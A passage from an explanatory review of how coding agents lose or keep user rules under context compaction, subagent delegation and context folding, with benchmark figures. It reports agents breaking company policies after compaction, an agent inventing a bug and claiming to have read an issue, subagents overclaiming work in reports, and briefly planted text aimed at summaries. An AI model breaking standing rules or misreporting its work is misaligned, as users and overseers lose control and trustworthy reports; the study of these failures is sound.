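Wang and colleagues built a test suite, ConPACT, to measure retention (whether the rule is still present after compaction) more broadly. They wrote 15 rules, such as "Don't open or read any file in the confidential folder", and put each one in the first user message of 50 long histories. These histories were about 100,000 tokens long and came from agents using tools, agents doing web research, and ordinary chats with ChatGPT. GPT-5.4-mini has a larger window, so it was given 20 histories of each kind at 220,000 tokens instead. GPT-5.4 judged whether the rule was still there after compaction, and agreed with a human on all 50 cases that both checked.

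The table shows the share of rules that survived. "Anthropic" is a general summarizing prompt, taken from Anthropic's documentation, with no specific instruction to include constraints.

| Method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes individual tokens | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
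| Gemma 4 E4B, Anthropic prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The paper's headline figure, that compaction kept 17% of rules on average, is the mean of these 24 numbers and doesn't estimate how many rules a typical coding agent would keep. A method that keeps only the last five turns is bound to lose a rule from the first one. Leaving out the two methods that don't write a summary raises the average to 23%, and GPT-5.4-mini with Pi's prompt keeps 64% of rules on average. The chats are also artificial, since the researchers made each one by joining about 128 separate conversations, and a summary of that many could reasonably leave out a preference from the first.

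A bigger difference from real agents is that the summary replaced the whole history. Wang and colleagues did not test the Codex method that keeps the user's recent messages. Because the research histories contain a single user message and the tool-use histories about nine, that method would probably have preserved most of the rules word for word.

Models can lose most of the rules even when told directly to keep them. When the researchers added a sentence to the Anthropic prompt telling the model to preserve every lasting constraint, retention on the chats rose from 1.3% to only 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3.

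### Length, placement and repetition

Rules are much more likely to survive summarisation when the history is short. In the tool-use histories, retention reached about 90% when the researchers cut the history to 10,000 tokens. Summaries hardly grow with the history, so a longer history leaves much less room for any one sentence. With Pi's prompt, gpt-oss-120b's summaries averaged 533 tokens for tool-use histories of about 10,000 tokens and 631 tokens for those of about 100,000, which are compression ratios of about 19 to 1 and 158 to 1.

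Compacting early also means compacting more often, which gives an agent more chances to lose a rule. An agent that compacts every 10,000 tokens does so ten times in 100,000. If each summary independently kept the rule 90% of the time, the rule would survive all ten in about 35% of sessions, almost the same as the 36% that gpt-oss-120b achieved by compacting once at 100,000. A real agent might do better, because a rule that is already under a heading in one summary may be easy to copy into the next. Wang and colleagues measured only single compactions, so their results don't show whether this happens. One reason to have subagents read the large files is that the main agent then compacts less often, which avoids the trade-off.

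Placement matters too. The figures below are for gpt-oss-120b with Pi's prompt on the tool-use histories.

| Where the user stated the rule | 50,000-token history | 100,000-token history |
|---|---|---|
| First message | 59% | 36% |
| Middle | 70% | 57% |
| Last message before compaction | 81% | 80% |

Summaries kept rules from the middle of the history more reliably than rules from the beginning, unlike in the "lost in the middle" experiments. The researchers' explanation is that the model copies most reliably from text near the summary request, which comes at the end. Halving the history brings early rules closer to that request but hardly moves late ones, and it improved retention of early rules while barely affecting late ones. This suggests that users who state their rules only at the start of a session risk losing them, and that restating them just before typing "/compact" may help.

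Repetition helped, but in the chats most of the improvement came in the first ten repetitions, with little more after about 30. Wording made a moderate difference. With the Anthropic prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 9% of plainly stated rules in the tool-use histories, 18% of those that began "For the rest of this session", 22% of those marked as important, and 24% of those with both.

### Rules from real projects

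Planted rules are unrelated to the surrounding work, so a summarizing model might drop them more readily than real ones. Wang and colleagues tested this with 126 constraints that people had written in GitHub issues (requests to fix or change software), along with the histories of the coding agents that worked on those issues. One constraint was that the developer should ignore certain errors about sending tracing data.

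No method kept more than 28.6% of these constraints. Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5%, because some agents had restated a constraint while working. LLMLingua-2 kept 0.8%.

The models still usually made the right choice. When gpt-oss-120b had to pick between a compliant and a non-compliant response, it chose the compliant one in 80% to 86% of cases after compaction, compared with 93% to 98% when the constraint appeared right before the question. For these constraints, compaction lowered compliance by 8 to 17 percentage points, far less than one would expect from the retention figures. Many of the constraints may describe what a sensible programmer would do without being told, or the work already done may have made the right choice obvious. The same models would have fewer such clues if the constraint were an arbitrary company rule.

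### What the multiple-choice test misses

Most of the compliance results in ConPACT come from questions with two answer choices, so a model that guesses scores 50%. For six of the rules, the researchers also let gpt-oss-120b respond freely and call tools. The table compares the two tests on the tool-use histories.

| What the model received | Multiple choice | Free response |
|---|---|---|
| Full history without the rule | 43% | 28% |
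| Full history with the rule at the start | 66% | 73% |
| Summary of the history with the rule | 49% | 32% |
| Summary, with the rule added at the end | 97% | 99.7% |

When the model could act freely, compaction removed nearly all the benefit of having stated the rule. The multiple-choice test makes this loss look smaller than it is. A language model judged the free responses. The percentages exclude responses it could not classify, but the pattern is the same whichever way those are counted.

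The second row also shows that gpt-oss-120b often broke a rule that was still in its context but 100,000 tokens back. Two small models, Qwen3 and Gemma 4, did worse. In multiple-choice tests on all 15 rules, having the rule at the start of the full history raised Qwen3's compliance only from 44.5% to 45.7%, and Gemma 4's from 37.9% to 39.3%. After compaction they scored 59.8% and 45.8%, although the summaries had kept the rule less than a fifth of the time. Part of this improvement may be unrelated to the rule, since a shorter context could also change which answer a model prefers by default. Still, the results suggest that keeping the full history is not necessarily a safe alternative to compaction.

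### From lost rules to broken rules

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) used seven newer models to test the link between losing a rule and breaking it. Each session of the benchmark, ConstraintRot, starts with a company policy, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. After some routine work, the harness compacts the history, and the user then asks for something that would break the policy. The agent must respond with one tool call, and a program checks what the call would do, for example by reading the recipient's address.

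The table shows how often each model broke the policy, with 27 sessions per figure.

| Model | Policy never given | Policy in full history | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
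| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

Chen points out that DeepSeek broke the policy more often after compaction (16 sessions) than when it had never received the policy (10 sessions), and suggests that the summary makes the forbidden task look normal. The difference could easily be chance. A simpler reading is that an agent whose summary lacks the policy acts much like one that never had it.

The agents never broke the policy when the summary kept it, and broke it 38% of the time when the summary left it out. These figures include sessions in which someone had planted text to influence the summary, but three other judges re-checked 81 compaction sessions and got nearly the same results, 0% and 40%. The 38% is close to the 37% from the inbox experiment, though the tasks were so different that this may be a coincidence.

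The best evidence that leaving a policy out of the summary causes violations is a small test with GLM-5.1. The model never broke the policy when it had an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the policy 60% of the time when given a summary without it, and never when the policy was added back to the same summary.

Compaction raised violations of ordinary company policies by 50 points on average, but raised violations of rules that match the models' safety training by only 6. The models still refused to disclose a customer's social security number without a rule against it, but they could not have learned from safety training that a company wants purchases kept under $100.

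In a separate test with three models, Chen varied where the policy came from. Compaction raised violations by 50 points when the policy was a user instruction, 45 when it was a saved memory and 33 when it came from a tool. Violations did not rise when the policy was in the system message, because the harness did not compact that message. This confirms that the models obey a policy that stays visible, but the result applies only to harnesses that also preserve the system message.

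### Swapping the summarizer

GLM-5.1's perfect score could mean that it follows rules well or that it writes good summaries. To find out, Chen had three models write the summaries and then ran all three as agents on each summary. The table shows violations of the company policies, with 15 sessions per cell.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
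| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM broke the policy in more than half of its sessions when it worked from another model's summary, so its own summaries had been preventing violations. The summarizer mattered more than the agent in this small test, but both contributed. With DeepSeek's summaries, the violation rate ranged from 33% to 93% depending on the agent. Chen therefore goes too far in concluding that only the summarizer is responsible. A developer whose harness allows a separate model for summaries, as Pi's does, could make an agent follow instructions more reliably without changing the agent's model.

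Summary length also mattered. When Chen cut the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the policy fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Chen's main experiment also used a tight limit, so its headline figure of 30% applies to aggressive compaction. The summaries in ConPACT averaged roughly 300 to 860 tokens, closer to the 300-word setting.

On the other hand, Chen's histories were only a few thousand tokens long, and ConPACT shows that rules disappear more often from long ones. These two departures from real use bias the result in opposite directions, so 30% could be too high or too low for a coding agent. Repeated compaction makes violations more common. In another of Chen's tests, they rose from 0% with no compaction to 78% after four rounds. According to badlogic, Codex warns users that multiple compactions can make the model less accurate.

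Chen also ran the test with components that developers use in real products, with 20 sessions for each result. With the summarizer from LangMem, a memory library for agents, DeepSeek broke the policy in 95% of sessions and GLM in 70%. With a component from Microsoft's AutoGen that keeps only the most recent messages, DeepSeek broke it in every session. GLM's summaries had been safe in Chen's own harness, so a model's good result in one harness may not carry over to another.

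### Keeping rules out of the summary

Chen's remedy is pinning, in which the harness stores the rules in a separate block, excludes it from compaction and restores it word for word afterwards. The harness also checks that the new context still contains the rules. Pinning reduced violations to zero in all seven models and added about 47 tokens. It still worked when the relevant policy was one of 16 pinned rules.

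A pinned policy could make an agent too cautious, so Chen also tested agents on permitted requests, such as an email to a colleague or a purchase below the limit. Agents with a pinned policy completed 99% of these requests, compared with 90% when the policy was in the ordinary history.

To pin rules, the harness has to identify which sentences are rules. The benchmark had one clearly stated policy, but a real user might mention a rule halfway through a message about something else. Wang and colleagues address this with an extractor, a small model (Qwen3.5-9B) that checks each message, as the user sends it, for any instruction that would still apply several turns later if the user asked about something unrelated. If it finds one, it adds a one-sentence version to a list, and the harness attaches that list to the end of the summary at each compaction.

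The extractor kept 94% of the rules in the tool-use histories, 95% in the research histories and 90% in the chats. Average compliance after compaction rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The extractor took at most about 13 seconds of computing per 100,000 tokens and required no change to the agent or the summarizer.

These results come from 15 rules that the researchers wrote themselves, each introduced with "For the rest of this session". That phrase clearly marks the kind of instruction the extractor looks for, and real users are rarely so clear. The retention score counts only missed rules, so it would not show whether the extractor had stored one-off requests as permanent rules. As the paper describes it, the extractor adds rules but does not remove them. That could cause trouble when a user changes a rule, since the models in Zhu and Yuan's tests usually enforced the rules on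 an outdated list. The extractor also reads only the user's messages, so it would miss a rule that the agent found in a project document.

When nobody was trying to trick them, Chen's agents never broke a pinned rule, while the inbox agent broke a restated one in 13 of 100 sessions. This may be because Chen's agents made one decision about one request that clearly broke the policy, whereas the inbox agent worked through hundreds of emails while the user kept telling it to continue. Keeping the rule in the context is necessary, but a long task still gives the agent many chances to break it.

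### Shortening the history without rewriting it

A harness can also save space by deleting old tool results and leaving everything else unchanged, including any rule the user typed. Tool results make up most of a coding agent's context and normally don't contain the user's rules. OpenCode, another coding agent, deletes old tool results separately from compaction. In the version that badlogic describes, it keeps the latest 40,000 tokens of tool output and removes older output if that would free more than 20,000 tokens.

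*The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer et al., 2025) is the best-known study of this approach. It found that masking, which replaces old tool results with placeholders, was as efficient as having a model write summaries. This finding is about task performance and cost, not whether agents follow standing instructions.

*Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes ReCAP, a more recent method that selects which parts of the history to keep. ReCAP records which earlier messages the model attends to as it works. When the user makes a new request, ReCAP uses those records and words from the request to choose which old messages to show the model. It always keeps every user message and the latest edit to each file. The full history stays in storage, so a message left out of one turn can return in the next, which is impossible once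 a summary has replaced it.

The researchers compared ReCAP with the full history and with Codex-style summaries, which also preserve the user's instructions. In SWE-Together, agents work on software projects with feedback from a simulated user. In Lost-in-Conversation, the user reveals the requirements for a short program over several messages. All scores are out of 100.

| Method | SWE-Together, Qwen3-Coder | SWE-Together, gpt-oss-20b | Lost-in-Conversation, Qwen3-Coder | Lost-in-Conversation, gpt-oss-20b |
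|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 24.4 | 8.2 | 65.6 | 26.4 |
| Codex-style summary | 28.7 | 8.1 | 75.4 | 36.8 |
| ReCAP | 28.5 | 9.0 | 85.4 | 67.6 |

On the software projects, ReCAP and summaries did about equally well. On Lost-in-Conversation, ReCAP did much better, even though the full histories averaged only about 1,000 tokens. All three methods kept the user's requirements, so the difference must come from the other text. ReCAP probably did better because it removed most of the model's earlier attempts, which the model had written before it knew all the requirements. That would fit the evidence that agents copy their earlier mistakes.

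Lost-in-Conversation comes closer to testing instruction-following than most coding benchmarks do, because a program has to meet requirements given in several messages. But those requirements define the task, and none is a standing rule about how the model should behave.

An early version of ReCAP selected which parts of the history to keep without protecting the user's words. In one case, a user had asked for an analysis of a GitHub issue and no code changes. The method kept a 215-character remark by the agent and dropped the user's 9,116-character message. The agent then claimed to have read the issue, invented a different bug, spent about twenty steps looking for files that did not exist, and submitted an unrelated code change.

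Protecting user messages would have prevented that failure, but it doesn't protect rules that come from elsewhere, such as the ones Gamage's agents read in a file. A harness that clears old tool output would delete those rules, whereas a summarizer might copy them into the summary.

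## Does delegating to subagents make an agent more reliable?

Delegating side work to subagents keeps the main agent's context small, but there is little evidence that it makes agents follow instructions more reliably. In the most detailed comparison, coding agents with subagents passed about 1 to 5 percentage points more of the hidden tests on randomly drawn tasks, and cost about three times as much. The tests checked whether the programs worked, not whether the agents followed standing instructions. Delegation can also make agents follow instructions less reliably, because a rule the user typed in conversation usually reaches a subagent only if the main agent repeats it.

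### How delegation works

In Claude Code, the main agent starts a subagent by calling a tool and passing it a brief that describes the job. According to Anthropic, the brief is the only channel from the main agent to the subagent, so it has to include any file paths, error messages and decisions the subagent needs. A user can choose which subagent runs, but the main agent still writes the brief.

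| The subagent receives | The subagent does not receive |
|---|---|
| Its own system prompt, plus details such as the working directory | The main agent's system prompt |
| The brief | The conversation, including any rules the user typed |
| CLAUDE.md and saved notes, with some exceptions | Files and tool results the main agent has already read |
| Definitions of the tools it may use | Skills the main agent has loaded |

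The exceptions are Explore and Plan, two built-in subagents that search and study code. They start without CLAUDE.md to save time and money. Anthropic reasons that the main agent reads their reports with CLAUDE.md in view, so the subagents don't need most of its rules. If they do need a rule, such as one to ignore a certain folder, the user should restate it when asking for the delegation. The newer documentation also lists a setting, omitClaudeMd, that apparently lets developers start other subagents without the file.

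A subagent inherits most of the main agent's tools unless its definition restricts them. Anthropic notes that the harness always removes a few, including the tool for asking the user a question. A subagent with unclear instructions therefore has to guess or return to the main agent. Requests for permission still reach the user.

If the subagent's context window fills, the harness compacts the subagent's history. When the subagent finishes, the harness passes its final message to the main agent word for word. The subagent's searches, edits and failed attempts stay in a separate transcript. The main agent may then shorten the message further when it answers the user.

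Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) describe a similar process in Codex in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* The main agent sends a message describing the job, the subagent works in its own conversation and reports back, and the main agent may then give it more work. In the version they tested, Codex forbade subagents unless the user's prompt allowed them. In both products, subagents normally edit the same files as the main agent, even though their contexts are separate.

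Claude Code also has an exception called a fork, a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation. A fork gets every rule the main agent can see, but also all the text that delegation is meant to leave out.

### What a 60,000-token search costs

Suppose an agent with 40,000 tokens in its context has to find and change the code that handles payments in a program. The search takes 30 steps and adds 2,000 tokens per step, or 60,000 in total. The agent then takes 40 more steps to make the change. If a subagent does the search instead, the main agent writes a 500-token brief and gets back a 1,000-token report. The subagent starts with 8,000 tokens in its own context, including the brief.

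The table uses the list prices Lyu and colleagues give for GPT-5.6 Sol, which are $4 per million new input tokens, $0.40 per million cached input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. It assumes caching always works and leaves out the search's own output tokens, which would be about the same either way.

| | The main agent searches | A subagent searches |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens added to the main context | 60,000 | 1,500 |
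| Share of a 200,000-token window | 30% | 0.75% |
| New tokens across both agents | 60,000 | 69,500 |
| Cost of the search | $1.07 | $0.77 |
| Cost of resending the added text for 40 more steps | $0.96 | $0.02 |
| Total | $2.03 | $0.79 |

Delegation saves 58,500 tokens in the main window. It also costs less in this example, even though the agents process more new text, because the main agent doesn't resend the search results 40 times. If the main agent had started with only 8,000 tokens and stopped as soon as it had the answer, delegating would have cost slightly more ($0.76 compared with $0.68). The cost of delegating also rises if the main agent has to reread the files to check the report, or if several subagents run overlapping searches.

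### The effect on random programming tasks

Subagents often add work instead of taking it over. Lyu and colleagues compared a single Codex agent with a main agent that could run up to 20 subagents at once. Both setups had to build whole programs for 30 randomly drawn tasks from each of two benchmarks. NL2Repo gives the agent a written specification of a Python library. ProgramBench also gives it a working copy of the program to rebuild, which it can run to see how the program behaves. The tests that graded the results were hidden, so the agents had to decide when they were done.

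| Benchmark and model | Single agent | With subagents | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | $3.02 → $11.56 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 → $18.32 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 → $5.52 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 → $14.30 |

Scores are the share of hidden tests passed. Subagents raised the average score in every row, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. But two runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average, which is more than any of these gains. Averaging over 30 tasks reduces this noise but doesn't eliminate it. On NL2Repo, the 95% interval for the gain ranges from -3.3 to +8.4 points. With GPT-6.1 Sol, more than half of the 4.7-point gain came from one task, where the single agent scored 13.0% and the agent with subagents scored 87.7%.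 The median gain was 1.5 points.

At equal cost, the single agent did as well as the main agent with subagents, or better. With GPT-5.6 Sol on ProgramBench, the single agent had passed 67.6% of the tests by the time it had spent $3, while the main agent with subagents did not yet have a working program at that cost. Runs that gave the subagents a cheaper model still cost more than the single agent's runs and ended with lower scores on both benchmarks.

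The subagents' behavior helps explain the extra cost. In one full set of ProgramBench runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, the main agents started 331 subagents, and only two wrote any of the program's code. The rest mostly ran the reference program and reported what it did. The main agents still wrote nearly everything themselves, and the subagents' checks added to that work.

### One sentence instead of subagents

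On ProgramBench, subagents helped more on hard tasks. Lyu and colleagues suspected that the extra checking was responsible, and tested this by adding a short instruction to the single agent's prompt. The instruction told the agent to try out the reference program's whole public interface before writing any code, record the results, and check its own program against them before finishing. The table shows GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on four hard tasks, with two or three runs per score.

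| Task | Single agent | Single agent told to probe | With subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| atlas, a database schema tool | 47%, $2.20 | 75%, $3.80 | 77%, $31.00 |
| gittype, a typing game | 52%, $3.00 | 78%, $8.90 | 75%, $20.30 |
| broot, a file browser | 59%, $2.90 | 72%, $10.20 | 74%, $27.10 |
| skeema, a database tool | 69%, $2.90 | 88%, $8.80 | 86%, $36.80 |

On these tasks, the instruction worked about as well as the subagents and cost much less. The researchers also read 17 of the single agent's runs by hand. In every one, the agent had stopped right after one of its own checks passed. On skeema, it had never tested its program against a running database.

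The instruction did not work as well elsewhere. Across all the hard tasks, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score by 6.7 points (subagents raised it by 8.8), but its median gain was only 1.3. It did not help when the same model ran in DeepSeek's harness instead of Codex. NL2Repo has no reference program, so the researchers told the agent to check every example in the specification instead, and its score fell on all four tasks they tried. In one run, the agent left two copies of the package in its folder, which made the package impossible to install, and the run scored zero.

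With the two newer models, the instruction made little difference to the average score. The average gain from subagents on the 16 hard tasks shrank from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 6.0 with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. The researchers attribute this to newer single agents working longer and checking more before they stop. On atlas, a single GPT-6.1 Sol agent passed 88% of the tests, and subagents added only two points.

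Most of the drop in that average comes from six hard tasks that were not in the random sample, including the four in the table. Their average gain fell from about 15 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to about 3 with GPT-6.1 Sol. Another task, quinn, went from a gain of 18 points to a loss of 28. On the remaining nine tasks, the average gain rose from about 4 points to about 6, though most of these nine comparisons rest on one run per setup. Newer models seem to need subagents less on tasks where the older model gave up far too early, but these results are not enough to conclude that they need them less in general.

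According to Lyu and colleagues, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that coordination helps less as the single agent gets stronger. They also cite Anthropic's 2025 account of its research system, in which several agents search for information in parallel. Token use alone explained 80% of the variation in that system's performance, so its advantage may have come largely from using more tokens rather than from dividing the work. Anthropic added that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does.

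### The same comparison with Claude Opus 5.5

Lyu and colleagues repeated part of the study in Claude Code with Opus 5.5, on ten of the random tasks from each benchmark. On ProgramBench, subagents raised the average score from 90.7% to 95.5% at 3.1 times the cost. Nearly all the gain came from three hard tasks, where scores rose by 12.6 to 18.6 points. On six of the others, the main agent started at most two subagents, and scores with and without subagents were within two points of each other.

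On NL2Repo, the average fell from 94.4% without subagents to 90.5% with them. The drop came from one task, in which the agent with subagents left out two helper functions that the hidden tests needed. Excluding that task, the averages were 94.0% and 94.5%, respectively.

Opus 5.5 also sometimes stopped too early. In one run on atlas, a single agent stopped after an hour at 81.7%. When the researchers made it continue for up to four hours, it reached 91.1%. A separate agent told to probe first reached 91.5%, but another single agent without that instruction worked until the four-hour limit and reached 91.7%. Because runs vary this much, the 91.5% is weak evidence that the instruction helped this model.

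Each setup in the main replication was run once per task. Most comparisons in the study used one to three runs, so the averages over many tasks deserve much more weight than the result for any one program.

### Does a fresh context help by itself?

A subagent starts with an empty conversation, which might help even when the work isn't divided among agents. To test this, Lyu and colleagues took code that a single agent had been working on for 8 to 12 hours, by which time its progress had slowed. One agent resumed the old conversation and relied on automatic compaction. Another started from the same code with an empty conversation, and its context was cleared again every three hours. They ran this comparison on three hard tasks, with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol.

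The fresh sessions made faster progress in the first hour in all six comparisons, though with GPT-5.6 Sol they led by at most 0.7 points. The final scores were close in five comparisons. In the sixth, GPT-6.1 Sol worked on delta, a program that displays differences between files. Two chains of fresh sessions improved the score from about 82% to 89% and 92%, while the resumed agent stayed at about 82%.

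The transcripts suggest that the resumed agent did worse because it focused on the one open problem listed in its notes, the coloring of code in different programming languages. In the next hour, 52 of its 55 comparisons with the reference program concerned this problem, although only one of the 173 failing tests did. It passed no additional tests. The two fresh agents read the notes and the manual, compared far more of the program's features, and passed 19 and 48 more tests.

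The prompt told the agents to keep comparing the two programs on new inputs, but the resumed agent mostly replayed stored ones. It seems to have followed its history more than the instruction, much as the trading agents in the goal-drift experiments copied their own past behavior. But this is one resumed run on one task. The narrowing had also begun before the restart, so the experiment does not show at what length it began.

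The researchers also gave the same code to a new main agent with subagents. This team improved the score sooner than the fresh single agents did, but it did no better at equal cost. For work that has stalled, a single agent with an empty context may therefore provide most of the benefit of a team.

Using subagents from the start did help on delta. After each setup had spent $260, the agent with subagents had passed 84% of the tests and the single agent 75%, even though both were told to keep working after they thought they were done. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the single agent wrote all 7,728 lines of its program in one file, while the agents working together split theirs into 22 files. The researchers think this split helped, but they did not test it by making a single agent write modules. On the other two tasks in this experiment, using subagents made little difference or made results worse.

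### When the parts do not fit together

Subagents can each do their own job well and still produce a program with missing connections between its parts. In an extra test, GPT-5.6 Sol built an interpreter for the programming language Lua, once as a single agent and once with subagents. In the team version, the main agent built the core and assigned each of the nine standard libraries to a different subagent. Two of those libraries needed access to the interpreter's record of which functions were running, but no agent had the job of providing it. Of the 76 tests that only the single agent's version passed, 69 depended on this missing connection. The single agent scored 94.5% and the team 90.1%, although the single agent had twice as much time.

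The loss on quinn with GPT-6.1 Sol had a similar cause. One subagent added a module that made every network client wait 30 seconds, long enough to make many tests fail.

Cognition had argued against this approach in a June 2025 essay, *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. It reasoned that every action involves unstated decisions, so agents that can't see each other's work will make conflicting choices. Its example was a Flappy Bird clone in which one subagent builds a background in the style of a different game and another builds a bird that doesn't match it. Cognition recommended a single agent with a continuous history, plus compression for very long jobs. The Lua result fits this argument well, since each subagent had a sensible brief but no brief covered the missing piece.

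Cognition's argument is weaker for subagents that only search or check, because they make few decisions that the main agent has to build on. It also doesn't explain all of the failures. On a compiler task called solar, a main agent added an error check that rejected any string followed by a line break, a pattern that occurs in every import line. The 27 tests it then ran all used one-line programs and didn't reveal the bug. A single agent could have made the same mistake.

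Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends subagents when a job requires reading ten or more files or has at least three independent parts. It advises against them for small tasks, steps that depend on each other, and edits to the same file.

### How a rule gets lost

None of these results measures how often a subagent obeys a standing instruction. Delegation gives the subagent a shorter context, which may help it follow the instructions it receives, but it may not receive all of them.

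Suppose a user writes "do not delete anything until I confirm" and later asks the agent to tidy up the project's tests. The main agent sends a subagent the brief "find the test files that nothing uses and remove them". The brief describes the task accurately but omits the rule. The subagent cannot look up the conversation, so it deletes the files unless the harness asks the user for permission. A summary that leaves out a rule causes the same kind of loss, but with delegation it can happen while the rule is still in the main agent's context.

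A simple calculation shows how much depends on the brief. Let $b$ be the probability that the brief includes the rule, $p$ the compliance rate of a subagent that has the rule, and $q$ the compliance rate of one that does not. The overall rate is

$$bp + (1-b)q$$

In Chen's experiments on compaction, agents that had lost a policy still complied about 62% of the time, so take $q = 0.62$. Suppose a subagent that knows the rule follows it 98% of the time. If 90% of briefs include the rule, compliance is about 94%. If only 70% do, compliance falls to about 87%, which is worse than leaving the job to a main agent that follows the rule 90% of the time in its long context. With these figures, delegation breaks even when about 78% of briefs include the rule. The 62% figure comes from a different setting and the other inputs are invented, but a developer could measure all of them.

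A subagent can also break a rule without mentioning it in its report. If the project requires the agent to run the tests before every commit, a subagent might commit without testing and report only that it fixed the bug. The main agent sees the report but not the commands, so it has no reason to object. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Lyu et al., 2026) found that agents claimed in their final reports to have done review work that their transcripts did not show, even when they had to delegate to subagents. Claude Code scans each report before the main agent reads it, but according to Anthropic, the scan looks for text that imitates the harness's own messages or mentions permission settings. It does not check whether the subagent followed the user's rules, so someone who wants to know has to read the transcript or inspect the files.

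Developers can make some of these failures less likely. They can limit a subagent to reading and searching, so that it cannot delete a file even if its brief doesn't forbid it. When Claude Code runs without a user present, they can also add the same text to the system prompt of every subagent except forks, so that those subagents receive a rule even if the main agent doesn't pass it on.

The long coding runs in Lyu and colleagues' study give one small piece of direct evidence on whether agents obey a prohibition. The prompt told agents never to leave the program in a state where it would not build. Two of the 30 runs with subagents ended that way, compared with none of the 38 single-agent runs. In one of the two, the main agent had merged a subagent's work into a large file and left the conflicts unresolved. The difference between the groups is too small to establish much, because if two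 failures had fallen at random among the 68 runs, both would have been in the subagent group about one time in five.

### Folding finished subtasks within one agent

A harness can also remove the details of a subtask without handing it to another agent. In Context-Folding, a 2025 method, the agent marks the start of a subtask, does the work itself and then writes down the result. The harness replaces the intermediate steps with that result. The original method also trains the model to judge when to start and close a subtask.

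Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Spine*, extend the idea to subtasks within subtasks. The agent uses one command to open a subtask and another to close it with a result. If $Q$ is everything in the context before the subtask opened, $B$ is the text of the subtask itself and $\mu$ is the result, closing it changes the context as follows:

$$Q \cdot B \rightarrow Q \cdot \mu$$

For example, an agent updating a parser might open a subtask to check whether the code still compiles. After several rounds of errors and repairs, it closes the subtask with the result "targeted crates compile" and returns to the parser. The error messages leave the context, but the unfinished work on the parser stays. Because $Q$ doesn't change, the provider can also reuse its cached computation. In one recorded migration of a software project, closing a large subtask cut the context from 65,815 tokens to 19,207.

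The researchers tested Spine in Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-Milestone, a benchmark in which agents work through 98 dependent milestones in seven software projects. The score combines how much of the new functionality works and how much of the old functionality still works.

| Method | Score | Milestones completed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with its usual compaction | 38.1% | 14 | $681 |
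| AgentDiet, which trims redundant text from the history | 36.5% | 12 | $1,099 |
| Context-Folding, without its training | 37.1% | 13 | $596 |
| A subagent for every subtask | 42.4% | 17 | $1,750 |
| Spine | 42.6% | 19 | $461 |

Spine and the subagents did about equally well, but the subagents cost nearly four times as much. The subagent setup was an extreme case because the agent had to delegate every subtask, however small. It made 32,650 requests to the model, compared with 8,792 for Spine. In one milestone, the main agent made twelve calls only to wait for other agents to finish. An agent that delegated only large searches would not have the same overhead. The comparison with Context-Folding is also not quite fair, because it leaves out the training that Context-Folding depends on.

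Folding shortens the agent's context only after the subtask is finished. If the agent in the payment example folded its search, its context would grow from 40,000 tokens to 100,000 before dropping to about 41,000. By the same arithmetic as before, the total cost would be about $1.11, compared with $0.79 for using a subagent and $2.03 for keeping everything in context.

Folding has an advantage over delegation for standing instructions. A rule that the user gave before the subtask opened stays in the context word for word during the subtask, so nobody has to copy it into a brief. A rule that arrives in the middle of a subtask can be lost. As Xiang and colleagues define the method, every message belongs to the innermost open subtask, and closing that subtask replaces its messages with the result. If the user typed "do not delete anything until I confirm" during the compilation check, the rule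 would disappear from the context when the check ended, unless the agent had included it in the result. A harness could avoid this by keeping all user messages outside the folded text, as ReCAP does when it shortens a history. The Spine experiments measured test results and cost, so they do not show how often agents would lose or break such a rule.

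## Should unrelated tasks get separate sessions?

Unrelated tasks should usually get separate sessions. When seven coding agents had to switch between unfinished tasks in one session, they completed 11.5 percentage points fewer of the main tasks than when they worked on each without interruption. There is much less evidence on whether an earlier task makes an agent break a later task's rules. A new session also removes rules that still apply, so the user has to carry them over.

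### What an earlier task leaves behind

Suppose a user spends the morning fixing a login bug with a coding agent. By noon the context contains source files, test output, several failed fixes, dozens of short bulleted replies, and the instruction "don't touch the test files", which the user meant only for the bug fix. In the same session, the user then asks the agent to rename a function throughout the project and describe the change in full paragraphs.

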